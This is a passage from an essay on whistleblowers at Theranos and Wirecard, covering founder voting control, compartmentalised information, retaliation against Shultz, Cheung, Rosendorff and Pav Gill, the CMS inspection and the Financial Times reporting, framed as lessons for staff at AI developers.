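# Whistleblowers at Theranos, Wirecard, Enron and Boeing, and what their cases show for AI developers

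## How control over the board, information and careers affects reporting

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Insiders matter because their jobs expose them to evidence that outsiders would have to look for. Whistleblowers spoke up in four of the best-known corporate scandals of recent decades, at Theranos, a Californian start-up that sold unreliable blood tests; Wirecard, a German payments company that reported cash it did not have; Enron, an American energy trader that hid debts and losses; and Boeing, the aircraft maker, two of whose 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

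Most companies send complaints up the hierarchy. This is sensible for complaints about a colleague or a local manager, but much less so for complaints about the leadership, because the report then reaches the person it accuses, or someone whom that person appointed and can dismiss. In *Whistleblowers*, the law professor DeMott recounts how Tyler Shultz, a junior employee at Theranos, wrote to the founder about discrepancies in the company's tests, got a hostile reply from her second-in-command, and resigned. Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could face the same difficulty if they object to what their leaders are doing.

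In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to people or bodies that may be able to act on them. Most researchers use this definition, which includes reports made inside the organisation that some earlier writers had left out. Near and Miceli also stressed that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves and so have to rely on someone who has it.

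An internal channel is a route for reports within the company, through a manager, the legal department, a hotline or the board. An external channel leads outside it, to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. Insiders sometimes use less common channels. DeMott mentions an anonymous letter-writer who revealed regulatory lapses at the drug maker Akorn to the company that had agreed to buy it, and the buyer got out of the deal. Retaliation is harm that someone suffers for reporting, such as dismissal, bad references, lawsuits or surveillance. Statutes forbid some retaliation, but only when the report is a protected disclosure, meaning that its subject, recipient and author meet the particular law's conditions.

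Independent verification means that someone the accused leader does not control checks the insider's claim. DeMott argues that people considering a report have less to fear when the investigators are organisationally distant from the accused. This works for a complaint about a regional sales manager, but no employee is distant enough from the chief executive, because everyone in the company ultimately reports to them. The board or someone outside the company therefore has to check claims against the chief executive.

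Near and Miceli divide whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the activity, and then whether to punish the whistleblower. A leader who is the subject of the report normally makes the last two decisions, or picks whoever makes them. The leader can also influence the first two by keeping the evidence ambiguous and by making a report look futile or harmful to the person making it.

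### Votes

Shareholders elect directors, and directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so a complaint about the chief executive formally belongs with the board. This stops working when the chief executive can replace the directors. Aran and Pollman (2024) point out in *Ousted* that founders who run their companies may draw power from day-to-day management, from a right to fill board seats, or from votes. In the strict sense, founder control means having enough votes to outvote all other shareholders and so choose the board. Founders usually get this control through supervoting shares, which carry many votes each and let a minority owner control a company.

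Suppose one person owns a fraction $s$ of a company in shares with $k$ votes each, and everybody else has one vote per share. That person casts $ks/(ks+1-s)$ of all votes, which is a majority when $s$ exceeds $1/(k+1)$. At Theranos $k$ was 100, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, so slightly less than 1 per cent of the shares would have been enough for control. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, owned far more than that, and the ratio meant she could sell a great deal of new stock to investors without losing control.

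The US securities regulator, the SEC (2018), said in its complaint against Holmes that she had "almost complete voting control". She was also both chair of the board and chief executive. A director who turned against her could do little more than argue or resign. She kept her voting majority for more than two years after the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing its findings about the company. She gave it up in March 2018, in a settlement in which she neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018).

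Markus Braun, the chief executive of Wirecard, had far less voting power. BusinessDay reported that he was the largest shareholder, with 8.6 million shares, but these made up only 7 per cent of the company. Each share carried one vote, so the other shareholders could have outvoted him at any annual meeting. If his shares had carried 100 votes each and the others one, he would have cast about 88 per cent of the total.

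### Information

Directors need a reason to outvote a leader, and secrecy can keep them from finding one. Pollman (2020) writes in *Private Company Lies* that Holmes kept information at Theranos in compartments so that only she had the full picture of the technology's progress. In its separate complaint against her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, the SEC (2018) alleged that he told laboratory staff to use code names in the company's computer systems for analysers bought from other manufacturers. The code names would keep even colleagues from knowing that Theranos was running some of its patient tests on those machines.

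Dividing information this way makes it harder for employees to report wrongdoing. Near and Miceli expect people to judge an activity wrongful when the evidence is unambiguous, but an employee who sees only part of the information rarely has such evidence. A leader can also respond to whatever the employee has found with context that the employee cannot check. Senior people have better information, but they tend to have a reason to keep quiet because, as DeMott observes, it may well incriminate them too.

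Directors can be just as poorly informed. Gary Roughead, a retired admiral on the Theranos board, testified that he learned of the extensive use of commercial analysers from press reports and did not then ask Holmes about it directly, according to BenefitsPRO (2017). His fellow director George Shultz, a former secretary of state and Tyler's grandfather, had assumed that the technology worked. "It didn't occur to me," he said of probing further, in testimony quoted in BioSpace's *Theranos Directors Admit Not Questioning Elizabeth Holmes as Allegations Arose*. Fortune (2014) reported that nearly all the other outside directors had come to the company through Shultz. Supervoting shares do not explain all of this, because a board with full power to dismiss Holmes might have done no better if it had trusted her as much.

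Wirecard is the clearer example because votes were not the obstacle there. In German companies of its type, shareholders elect a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board. Tina Kleingarn sat on Wirecard's supervisory board until the end of 2017 and later testified to a parliamentary inquiry. In the Bundestag's transcript of that session, *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/6* (2020), she says that papers on acquisitions and loan guarantees often contained too little information for the board to make a decision. Members asked for more, got half of it, and asked again. In about March 2017 she raised the problem with Braun and proposed minimum standards for such papers. He agreed readily, but the result was not what she had intended.

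She also pressed for an audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts and the auditors and who should be independent of management. She wanted one because the management board attended meetings of the full supervisory board, whereas an audit committee could meet the finance chief, the finance staff and the auditor without the chief executive. In the summer of 2017 Braun promised to support one, as one of the conditions for her consent to his choice of finance chief. Wirecard set up the committee in early 2019, more than a year after she had left. Until then, it had said it had no audit committee because its board was small. The chairman of the supervisory board also chaired the new committee, contrary to the German governance code. DSW, a German shareholders' association, considered that Wirecard had failed to meet even the minimum requirements for effective supervision.

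Kleingarn's complaint was about governance. She told the inquiry that she had found Braun's strategy convincing at the time, but she wrote in her resignation letter, which the committee's chairman read out, that there were no adequate checks and balances between the two boards and that management regarded oversight as a burden. In its *Annual Report 2018* (2020), Wirecard told the shareholders who had elected her that she had resigned for "personal reasons".

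### Careers

Near and Miceli argue that people decide whether to report wrongdoing by considering whether the report is likely to stop it and how they are likely to suffer for making it. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80 per cent of respondents named effectiveness as one of their two most important considerations, and about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation. Start-up employees may differ from civil servants, and respondents may have preferred to give the nobler reason. If those proportions are even roughly right, control over the board discourages reports even when nobody has been threatened, because employees can see that reporting would change nothing.

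Near and Miceli expect people to report more readily when they have other job prospects, and organisations to punish whistleblowers more readily when they can do without them. A junior technician in a first job may see the evidence directly, but has few other job prospects and is easy to replace.

The simplest way for a company to put pressure on employees is through references, since a future employer will usually want to hear from the last one. Equity is a less obvious source of pressure. Start-up employees take part of their pay in shares or options that they cannot easily sell, so a report that brings down the company also wipes out the savings of the person who made it and of their colleagues. Pollman reports that the options of more than ten thousand employees became worthless at WeWork, an office-rental start-up whose planned flotation collapsed in 2019 once investors had seen its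 losses and its governance. Listed companies can create the same tie, and Enron's employees held much of their retirement savings in Enron stock.

Even without a confidentiality agreement, DeMott explains, American law bars employees from using their employer's confidential information for their own or anyone else's purposes. That rule doesn't apply when they report a crime to law enforcement or warn someone whom the illegal conduct will harm. Journalists fall into neither group, so an employee who talks to one is more exposed than an employee who talks to the police. An agreement also gives the company grounds to sue, and a lawsuit can hurt the employee long before a court decides it. Shultz's parents spent $400,000 on lawyers after Theranos pursued him, more than most junior employees' parents could afford.

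### Control at the four companies

Only one of the four companies had founder control.

| Company | Who held the votes | Who led the company | The board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Holmes, through supervoting shares | Holmes, founder and chief executive | Holmes chaired it and could replace its members |
| Wirecard | Dispersed shareholders; Braun was the largest, with 7 per cent | Braun, chief executive for 18 years | Separate supervisory board, with no audit committee until 2019 |
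| Enron | Dispersed shareholders | Kenneth Lay, founding chairman and for most of its life chief executive | Lay chaired it; it had an audit committee |
| Boeing | Dispersed shareholders, many of them institutions | Professional managers | The chief executive also chaired it until October 2019 |

Braun's hold on Wirecard rested on his long tenure. He counted 18 years in charge in his resignation statement, *The Management Board Of Wirecard AG Publishes The Attached Personal Statement* (Braun, 2020). Lay had led Enron since the merger that created it in 1985, and his standing with the directors owed much to that, but he owned far too few shares to outvote the other shareholders. Boeing had no dominant owner. At three of the four companies, shareholders had the legal power to replace the leadership throughout but lacked the information that would have made them want to. In these cases at least,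 control over information looks more important than control over votes. Voting control seems to help leaders keep their posts once the information is out.

### Who was decisive

Someone has to learn of wrongdoing, prove it and have the power to stop it, and one person seldom does all three. DeMott recounts the facts behind *Dirks v. SEC*, a 1983 US Supreme Court case in which different people played these roles. Former officers of an insurance company knew that it was committing fraud but could not get state regulators to act. They told a securities analyst, who investigated and discussed his findings with clients and investors. Those investors sold their shares, and the price collapsed. The state insurance authority impounded the company's records only after that.

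The decisive actor in a case is the person or body without whose action the wrongdoing would probably have continued much longer. The test is to imagine that one candidate had not acted, with everything else as it stood at that moment, and ask what would probably have happened next. DeMott reasons in much this way about Theranos. Shultz had complained to New York's health department, his grandfather and Holmes before he talked to the *Wall Street Journal*, and DeMott judges that publication in the newspaper most likely doomed the company. But publication also put pressure on a federal regulator, which later confirmed serious problems with the blood tests. If the regulator would not have acted about as soon without the articles, and the articles would not have closed the laboratories without the regulator, then both were decisive.

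A case may also have no single decisive actor, because if two actors were each about to end the matter, removing either one would change little. What counts as "much longer" also depends on the harm, since a few months can matter more when patients or airline passengers are at risk than when a balance sheet is overstated. The best-known whistleblower may not be the decisive actor because, as DeMott notes, the person the media call the whistleblower may have arrived after somebody else had set events going. Nor does the decisive actor have to care about the wrongdoing, since a lender who refuses to renew a loan can end a fraud without having heard of it.

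All these judgements are about what would probably have happened, which nobody can check. They also draw only on wrongdoing that was exposed, because wrongdoing that stayed hidden can't be studied. This selection effect probably makes journalists and regulators look more dependable than they are.

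## Theranos: laboratory staff, a federal inspection and a newspaper

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip instead of tubes drawn from a vein. In September 2013 the company began testing customers of Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain. According to *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023), Theranos never used its own analyser, the Edison, for more than 12 types of test on patients, and did most of its testing on commercial machines. The brief is partisan, because prosecutors wrote it to defend a conviction on appeal, but it cites testimony and the company's own messages throughout.

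By the launch date, Theranos had not validated any test for patients on any version of its device. Several scientists resigned before the launch because the company was about to test patients on unreliable machines. When they raised concerns, Holmes said she had made a promise to Walgreens and had little choice.

Three other employees later took their objections outside the company. Adam Rosendorff, a physician, directed the clinical laboratory from April 2013 to November 2014. Erika Cheung tested patient samples there from October 2013 to April 2014. Tyler Shultz joined in 2013, straight after graduating from Stanford, and left after eight months.

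### What they saw in the laboratory

Before a laboratory offers a new test, it has to show that the test is accurate and gives consistent results when repeated. Shultz worked in the group that did this at Theranos. He found that results varied widely when the same blood was retested, and that Theranos routinely dropped outlying values from its validation reports, according to San Francisco broadcaster KQED's summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2016 profile of him.

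He also told Smith (2025), in *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal*, that his team had tested themselves for syphilis and more than 20 per cent had got a false positive. Theranos approved the test anyway. One team gives only a rough estimate, but an error rate near that would make the test too unreliable to use. At 20 per cent, if 10 in every 1,000 customers had syphilis and the test detected all 10, it would also flag about 198 healthy people, so only about one positive in 20 would be real.

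Laboratories routinely check a test already in use by running a sample whose value they know, a process called quality control. If the result falls outside set limits, staff are supposed to stop and find the cause before they test patients. Cheung testified that the Edisons "frequently failed" these checks, as KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial* reported. MassDevice, a trade publication, reported that she gave failure rates of about 30 per cent for a prostate test and more than 50 per cent for thyroid tests. Staff would then delete up to two of the six data points to get a pass, according to BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*, and Cheung said the laboratory had no rule about which points to delete.

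Suppose the true value is 100 and the six readings are 70, 95, 98, 102, 105 and 140. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 22 per cent of their mean. Removing the 70 and the 140 lowers it to about 4 per cent, but the machine is no more reliable than before, and the next patient's result may well be as inaccurate as the readings that were removed.

Laboratories discard readings for good reasons, such as an air bubble in the sample, but they need a rule set before they see the data. Theranos had no official rule. Rosendorff admitted under cross-examination that he had approved the informal practice, according to *Elizabeth Holmes' defense strikes back in cross-examination of lab director* (2021), so the laboratory's most senior whistleblower was partly responsible for what junior staff complained about.

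A laboratory can pass all its own checks and still be consistently wrong, so the law also requires proficiency testing. An outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories without telling them the values, and compares their results. This only works if each laboratory handles the samples as it would a patient's. Shultz saw Theranos run them on other manufacturers' analysers, even for tests that it ran on its own Edison for patients, so good scores did not show that the Edison was accurate. Rosendorff testified that management was "paying lip service" to the requirement and gave him no resources for his own plans, according to *Was Elizabeth Holmes like Steve Jobs?* (2021).

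When a doctor was puzzled by a patient's cholesterol figures, Holmes's brother Christian asked Rosendorff for a "constructive" way to handle the query. Rosendorff thought the test was at fault and objected to defending the numbers, RWC Pulse reported. Other errors were more frightening, according to trial evidence: one woman's results pointed to a miscarriage when her pregnancy was healthy, a man's results indicated late-stage prostate cancer that he did not have, and Theranos wrongly told another patient that she had HIV.

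### Complaints inside the company

Cheung took the failed checks to her managers, who ignored her. Balwani responded angrily, and she quit after a meeting with him, according to ABC11's trial diary. Holmes's lawyers later stressed that Cheung had less education and experience than her colleagues. Bloomberg News' *Elizabeth Holmes' lawyer pokes at whistle-blower, delicately* (2021) describes how they also emphasised her distance from Holmes in the hierarchy. But Cheung ran the machines herself, so her rank is weak evidence about whether she was right.

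Shultz had far better access. He raised the discarded values with Holmes, who sent him to a vice-president, who told him that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results. On 11 April 2014 he emailed Holmes to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality controls, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. She forwarded the email to Balwani. In his reply, Balwani belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics and said he had taken the time to respond only because of who Shultz's grandfather was, according to Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower* (2016). Shultz resigned the same day.

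That grandfather, George Shultz, sat on the board, so Tyler could put his case to a director in private, which almost no junior employee can do. George was not persuaded, and told him that medical evacuation helicopters in Afghanistan were using the devices and that surgeons thought they were revolutionising their field. General James Mattis, who also sat on the board, later confirmed at the trial that the military had never used the device to treat soldiers in battle. George was judging the complaint by what he had heard from the company, with no independent verification. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Tyler kept trying and urged him to lead the board in holding Holmes to account, but that he would not. George could not have removed Holmes, because she had voting control, but he could have resigned or called in a regulator.

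Rosendorff had formal authority, because American law holds a laboratory's director responsible for its results. He repeatedly told Holmes and Balwani that he was worried about the Edison, and at one point asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's licence, Dark Daily reported. Some evidence favours Holmes. She once emailed him not to do anything "you're not completely confident in", and Courthouse News noted during his testimony that no employee had yet told the jury that she had personally pressed them to lie. But Rosendorff testified that he "felt pressured to vouch for tests" he did not trust, according to Oxygen. After he left, Theranos gave his post to Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours in total that year.

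### Going outside

Shultz had also complained to New York State's health department under an alias. Accounts differ on whether he did this shortly before or shortly after he resigned. Theranos went on using the Edison on patients for more than a year after the complaint.

Inspectors had visited the laboratory in 2013 and missed the problem. According to Colthurst and colleagues, Holmes had them led along a route that passed only commercial machines. Rosendorff testified that nobody was to enter or leave the room that held the Edisons that day, and that as far as he knew the inspectors never saw one.

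To prepare for a dispute, Rosendorff forwarded work emails to his private account before he left. He also considered a *qui tam* lawsuit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of any money recovered. Months later he spoke off the record to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Journal*. O'Brien's *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story* identifies him as Carreyrou's first source. CBS News' *WSJ Reporter Carreyrou Heralds Former Theranos Lab Director's 'Courage'* quotes his testimony that he "felt obligated from a moral and ethical perspective to alert the public".

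Shultz talked to Carreyrou on a prepaid phone he had bought with cash, and Cheung talked to Carreyrou too. According to Dark Daily, Carreyrou later said he could not have broken the story without all three sources. They had seen different stages of the work, so together they could show that the faults ran from validation to the reports doctors received. A company can also dismiss one former employee as disgruntled or confused more easily than three.

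Cheung did not go to a federal regulator until September 2015, almost a year and a half after she had left Theranos. She complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees American clinical laboratories. The matter had "really started to eat me up inside", she explained in *Mystery Men*, an episode of the ABC podcast *The Dropout*.

### Lawyers and private investigators

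Holmes and Balwani learned of Carreyrou's investigation in spring 2015 and tried to identify his sources. By May, Balwani had texted Holmes the first names of all three, and she had replied "I know". Theranos threatened the sources with lawsuits. Its lawyer was David Boies, whom Fortune (2015) ranked among the most powerful lawyers in the country.

The jury heard that Boies had threatened Cheung, according to Law360's *David Boies Threatened Theranos Whistleblower, Jury Told*. One night a man waited in the car park outside her new workplace and handed her a letter from the law firm threatening to sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The envelope had the address of a friend she had only just moved in with, so she concluded that the company was having her followed. This account comes from Prison Professors, a blog that covered the trial and a weaker source than the court record,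 though Cheung also described the visit to her workplace on the podcast. The blog also reported that when prosecutors put it to Holmes that Theranos had hired two investigation firms to help it act against Cheung, she answered "I'm not sure".

Tyler Shultz met the company's lawyers at the house of his grandfather, George Shultz, where they were waiting out of sight. They had told George they wanted a confidentiality agreement, but they demanded that Tyler sign papers taking back what he had said or face a ruinous lawsuit. They also pressed him to name other sources. His parents urged him to sign whatever the company wanted and move on, as he recalled in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*. He refused. Private investigators followed him. The family's legal bill was $400,000, a figure he has since put at nearly $500,000. His parents told him they would sell their house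 to pay for his defence but begged him not to make them. He applied to the SEC for a whistleblower award but had received nothing a decade later.

Rosendorff stayed anonymous for six years and then testified in open court, where Holmes's lawyers questioned him for four days. They attacked his competence as a laboratory director and brought up his record at other companies (Fortune, 2021).

Holmes testified that the legal threats were meant to protect trade secrets. She did not concede that they were retaliation, but she called her efforts "aggressive" and said she regretted them. "I think I mishandled the entire process," she said of her dealings with the *Journal*, in testimony quoted by Dark Daily. The trade-secrets defence has some basis, because all three had talked to a journalist, and American law gives employees less freedom to disclose information to the press. But it doesn't explain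 why the lawyers wanted Shultz to retract what he had said, since a retraction doesn't protect a secret.

None of the three backed down. How many of their colleagues kept quiet because of what happened to them is anyone's guess.

### The article and the inspection

The *Journal* had helped build Holmes's reputation. In September 2013 it ran a piece, which she had reviewed and approved, saying that Theranos devices could run more than 1,000 laboratory tests. She sent it to investors that December. Rupert Murdoch, whose family controls the newspaper's parent company, later invested in Theranos.

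Holmes tried to stop Carreyrou's story before publication. Carreyrou has since written that she appealed to Murdoch in person and that he left the decision to his editors. Murdoch stood to lose a great deal of money, so his response is some evidence of the newspaper's independence. But the three whistleblowers were also lucky, because nothing obliged him to respond that way and they could not have known that he would.

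The article came out on 15 October 2015. By then federal inspectors had already been inside the laboratory.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Shultz emails Holmes and resigns; Cheung leaves |
| November 2014 | Rosendorff leaves |
| Spring 2015 | Holmes and Balwani learn of Carreyrou's investigation |
| By July 2015 | Theranos stops using the Edison on patients |
| August and September 2015 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, and CMS arrive unannounced |
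| 15 October 2015 | The *Journal* publishes its first article |
| 20 November 2015 | CMS finishes its work on site |
| 25 January 2016 | CMS sends its findings to Theranos |
| 18 March 2016 | CMS rejects the company's reply and proposes sanctions |
| Late 2016 | Theranos closes its clinical laboratory |

The CMS inspectors found that the laboratory failed to meet five of the basic conditions for running one. They judged that the failings in haematology put patients in "immediate jeopardy", meaning they had already caused serious harm or were "likely to cause, at any time, serious injury or harm, or death" (The Washington Post, *CMS*, 2016). Only 95 of more than 17,000 American laboratories surveyed had failed the haematology condition, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. The finding covered a test of how quickly blood clots (Dark Daily, 2016), which doctors use to set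 doses of blood thinners. A wrong dose can cause a stroke or a haemorrhage. In six months, 81 patients had received haematology results without adequate quality control, according to Fortune (2016).

The gravest finding concerned clotting tests, which Theranos ran on commercial equipment rather than the Edison. The laboratory was doing dangerous work even with machines that worked elsewhere. This was partly convenient for Holmes, who fought to blame poor laboratory practice instead of the device when the company answered CMS.

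The inspectors also confirmed what the junior staff had reported. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) faulted Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, about a month after Shultz and Cheung left. The company replied that it had run quality controls before that date. CMS answered that Theranos had still not explained how it decided the number and type of checks or what counted as a pass. Cheung had made a similar complaint. Proficiency testing had gone badly even on a commercial machine. In one 2014 round, four of the laboratory's five results for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks, fell outside the acceptable range for all participants.

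In its reply, Theranos offered to void only the Edison results from the device's worst periods. It would group quality-control readings in batches of ten and void patient results from the period covered by any batch whose standard deviation exceeded 30 per cent of the mean. That limit is very lenient, because if errors follow the usual bell curve, a machine just inside it would give readings more than 30 per cent from the mean about a third of the time. CMS rejected the entire reply and wrote that it showed "a lack of understanding" of the rules.

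Holmes had by then hired an experienced laboratory director, Kingshuk Das. He told her that the Edison was detecting a prostate marker in women, and he concluded that it was unsuitable for clinical use. In March 2016 Theranos voided all of the 50,000 to 60,000 patient results that the device had produced in 2014 and 2015. Das testified that federal regulations required the company to do so.

CMS proposed to revoke the laboratory's licence, which would bar its owners from running any laboratory for two years. It also proposed a fine of $10,000 per day of non-compliance, according to G2 Intelligence's *Theranos Faces New Challenges and Increasing Federal Scrutiny*. CMS imposed the revocation and the ban that July. In 2017 Theranos agreed to keep its clinical laboratory closed for at least two more years, and the company dissolved in 2018.

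### What the newspaper and the regulator each added

The public pressure that DeMott mentions may have made CMS firmer from October onwards, but it cannot have prompted an inspection that began in September. CMS called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey". Laboratories have to renew their certificates every two years, so inspectors would probably have come around then anyway. The important difference from 2013 was the complaint, which gave the inspectors an insider's account of what to look for.

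Without the article, CMS would probably still have found the faults and forced Theranos to correct them. But few people outside the company might have understood how bad they were. As late as April 2016, Holmes was playing down the agency's concerns to one of her largest investors, who would have had little else to go on without the press. Several trial witnesses described the article as pivotal in their understanding of what the device could do. Soon after publication, before CMS had issued any findings, Walgreens was "posturing to walk away", in Holmes's words, and had complained of learning things from the media that it should have heard from Theranos.

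Without the inspection, the article might well have ruined the business, but more slowly and with the laboratory still open. Holmes responded to the article by claiming on live television that every test Theranos offered could run on its own device, when none of them did. A newspaper cannot compel a laboratory to hand over the records that would settle such a dispute, or to withdraw a result. Judging by what would probably have happened without them, CMS was decisive for patients and the *Journal* for investors and business partners.

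Theranos had stopped using the Edison on patients by July 2015, before the inspectors came and before the *Journal* had published anything, which fits neither account. Carreyrou's questions may have prompted the decision. That spring Balwani was already writing to Holmes that the company was overexposed and lacked "solid substance". Fear of the FDA could explain the decision to stop just as well.

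### The trials

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani jointly with defrauding investors and patients, but the court tried them separately. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against particular investors. It could not agree on three other investor counts, and it acquitted her on the four patient counts that remained after the court dismissed a fifth. Later that year another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients.

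The three whistleblowers had worried mainly about patients, and the jury acquitted Holmes on the counts concerning patients. The jurors could have done so without believing that the tests worked, because they had to decide whether she had intended to defraud patients. She conceded in her testimony that the CMS report had vindicated the quality-control concerns that Cheung and Shultz raised in early 2014. Two of her three wire-fraud convictions concern investments made in October 2014, six months after Shultz's email. If anyone with power over Holmes had acted on the email, those investors would probably have kept their money.

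The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. A federal appeals panel upheld both convictions, both sentences and an order to repay $452 million (Nguyen, 2025, *USA v. Holmes*). The court denied Holmes a rehearing (ABC7 News, *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition*), and the panel affirmed the convictions again in an amended opinion that December.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Coopersmith, 2026), Balwani's lawyer then asked the Supreme Court to review the case, objecting, among other things, to the testimony of Rosendorff and another laboratory scientist. The appeals court had accepted that the trial judge was wrong to admit parts of this testimony as ordinary testimony, because they were expert opinion, but had held that both men would have qualified as experts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in October 2026 (*Justices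 Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*, Law360).

Holmes has asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence. She had almost six years left to serve in January 2026 (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). By September 2026, she reportedly had approval to move in August 2027 to a halfway house, a supervised residence for prisoners nearing release (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

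## Wirecard: an in-house lawyer, the Financial Times and a regulator that pursued the critics

Wirecard, based in a suburb of Munich, processed card payments for merchants. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, and that month it forced out Pav Gill, an in-house lawyer who later helped to expose it. Unlike the Theranos whistleblowers, who had seen the faulty blood tests themselves, Gill learned of the fraud from colleagues. They came to him because his job included investigating such complaints.

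### Project Tiger

Gill joined Wirecard in Singapore in September 2017 as its first in-house lawyer for the Asia-Pacific region. He covered 13 markets, according to Silicon Canals, and reported to Munich. Within months, two employees told him that colleagues were falsifying the accounts. Much of what is publicly known about the following year comes from Gill, mainly from an interview with three *Financial Times* journalists, Dan McCrum, Stefania Palma and Olaf Storbeck, which the NZ Herald republished. The interviewers had a stake in the story, because McCrum and Palma had broken it with Gill's help and the German authorities had then investigated them.

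Wirecard opened an internal inquiry code-named Project Tiger. Fraud Conference News' *The Power of the Small* reported that Gill called it Project Phoenix because he expected the company to recover once it had removed a few wrongdoers. The main suspect was Edo Kurniawan, a young Indonesian who ran accounting in the region. Gill thought he had strikingly little experience for someone so senior. Kurniawan had also promoted people who lacked the experience for their finance jobs, which may have made them less likely to notice irregularities or object to them.

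The company hired an outside law firm, Rajah & Tann, whose report covered businesses in Hong Kong, Malaysia and the Philippines, among other places. The investigators also got a copy of Kurniawan's mailbox. Daniel Steinhoff, the deputy general counsel responsible for compliance, authorised the copying, and Gill says nothing would have happened without him.

An investigator may learn little from a good forgery alone, because it looks much like a real contract. A mailbox can show how somebody made the forgery, and its contents stay the same even if a witness changes their account under pressure. The copied mailbox showed that staff had emailed themselves other companies' logos and put together fake contracts and invoices. It also held evidence of invented customers, which turned out to matter far more than the forgeries in Asia.

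Wirecard's leaders took no action against the suspects. A normal company "would have suspended these people even if it was just for show", Gill said. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, took control of the inquiry, even though he was responsible for the Asian business it was investigating.

DeMott's advice that investigators should be organisationally distant from the accused would have favoured Munich over Singapore. But Munich was not distant either, because Kurniawan regularly flew there for meetings and the region's most senior manager sat on the management board there. Gill could hardly have known this at the start, when he and his colleagues thought the problem was local. According to Fraud Conference News, the board later introduced an anonymous whistleblowing scheme to weed out troublemakers. If that was its purpose, the company had turned an internal channel into a means of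 retaliation.

### Gill's exit and his mother's phone call

One of Wirecard's Indonesian businesses asked Gill to come to Jakarta to see a presentation. By then he had received a death threat, and an executive implicated in the inquiry had boasted that his wife's family had connections to drug lords. Gill refused to go. Days later the company told him to resign with a good reference or be fired, according to Singapore Management University's account (SMU, 2023).

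Gill resigned because he felt he had neither the strength nor the money to fight. Before leaving, he copied some of the incriminating data "just as a shield". Wirecard might still have escaped exposure, because Gill was willing to start a new job and forget about it. But bad references then ruined his job applications. Some interviewers asked so much about why he had left that he suspected they were trying to make him break his non-disclosure agreements. Neighbours told him that strange men were taking an interest in his flat, and he believed someone was following him.

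The surveillance is still only a suspicion. The references had a greater effect on what happened. They made it harder for Gill to move on to another job, so he had much less to lose by going to the press, and he still had the documents.

Even so, it was his mother, Sokhbir Kaur, who contacted the *Financial Times* in October 2018. She had a law degree and had been a senior banker, and she had been searching for ways to expose the company while her son looked for work. She arranged a first meeting at Singapore's Changi Airport and attended later ones, where she insisted that the reporters protect him. Kaur had never worked for Wirecard, so she was not a whistleblower herself, and the company could not threaten her career.

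Gill had not gone to the police. The company forged documents, so he feared it could forge some about him, and he thought it would sound far-fetched to say his employer was trying to destroy him. He has since proposed official agencies, separate from the police, where frightened employees could describe what they had seen and ask what to do. The newspaper filled that role for him, though he had to wait several nerve-racking months for the first story.

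### The stories of 2019

On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that a senior Wirecard executive was suspected of using forged contracts. The company called the article "inaccurate, misleading and defamatory", but within days Braun, the chief executive, conceded to analysts that the story was broadly right. He cast doubt on the source instead, suggesting that "somebody with malicious intent" had leaked the documents. A leaker's motives have no bearing on whether an invoice is forged, but investors could not see the invoices and had only Braun's word and the newspaper's to rely on.

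Gill fought back under a pseudonym on Twitter and helped the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* with critical stories. He now regrets insulting ordinary investors, who had seen their shares rise and had little reason to believe an anonymous account.

The forgeries in Singapore involved fairly small sums, and a company of Wirecard's size could have survived them. The *Financial Times* then turned to what Wirecard called third-party acquiring. An acquirer handles card payments for merchants. Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies did this work and paid it a commission. In March 2019 the newspaper's reporters visited the Philippine address of one partner and found a retired seaman and his family, who were puzzled to hear that an international payments business was based in their home. In April the newspaper reported that three such partners supplied most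 of Wirecard's profits.

On 15 October 2019 the Financial Times published internal spreadsheets that listed customers supposedly served through a partner in Dubai. Reporters had contacted the customers, as any auditor or regulator with the same list could have done, and many had never heard of the partner.

Wirecard sued the newspaper and accused its journalists of colluding with short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. The accusation was serious because a short seller who knew about a damaging article in advance could make a lot of money. The newspaper commissioned a law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of collusion.

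### BaFin

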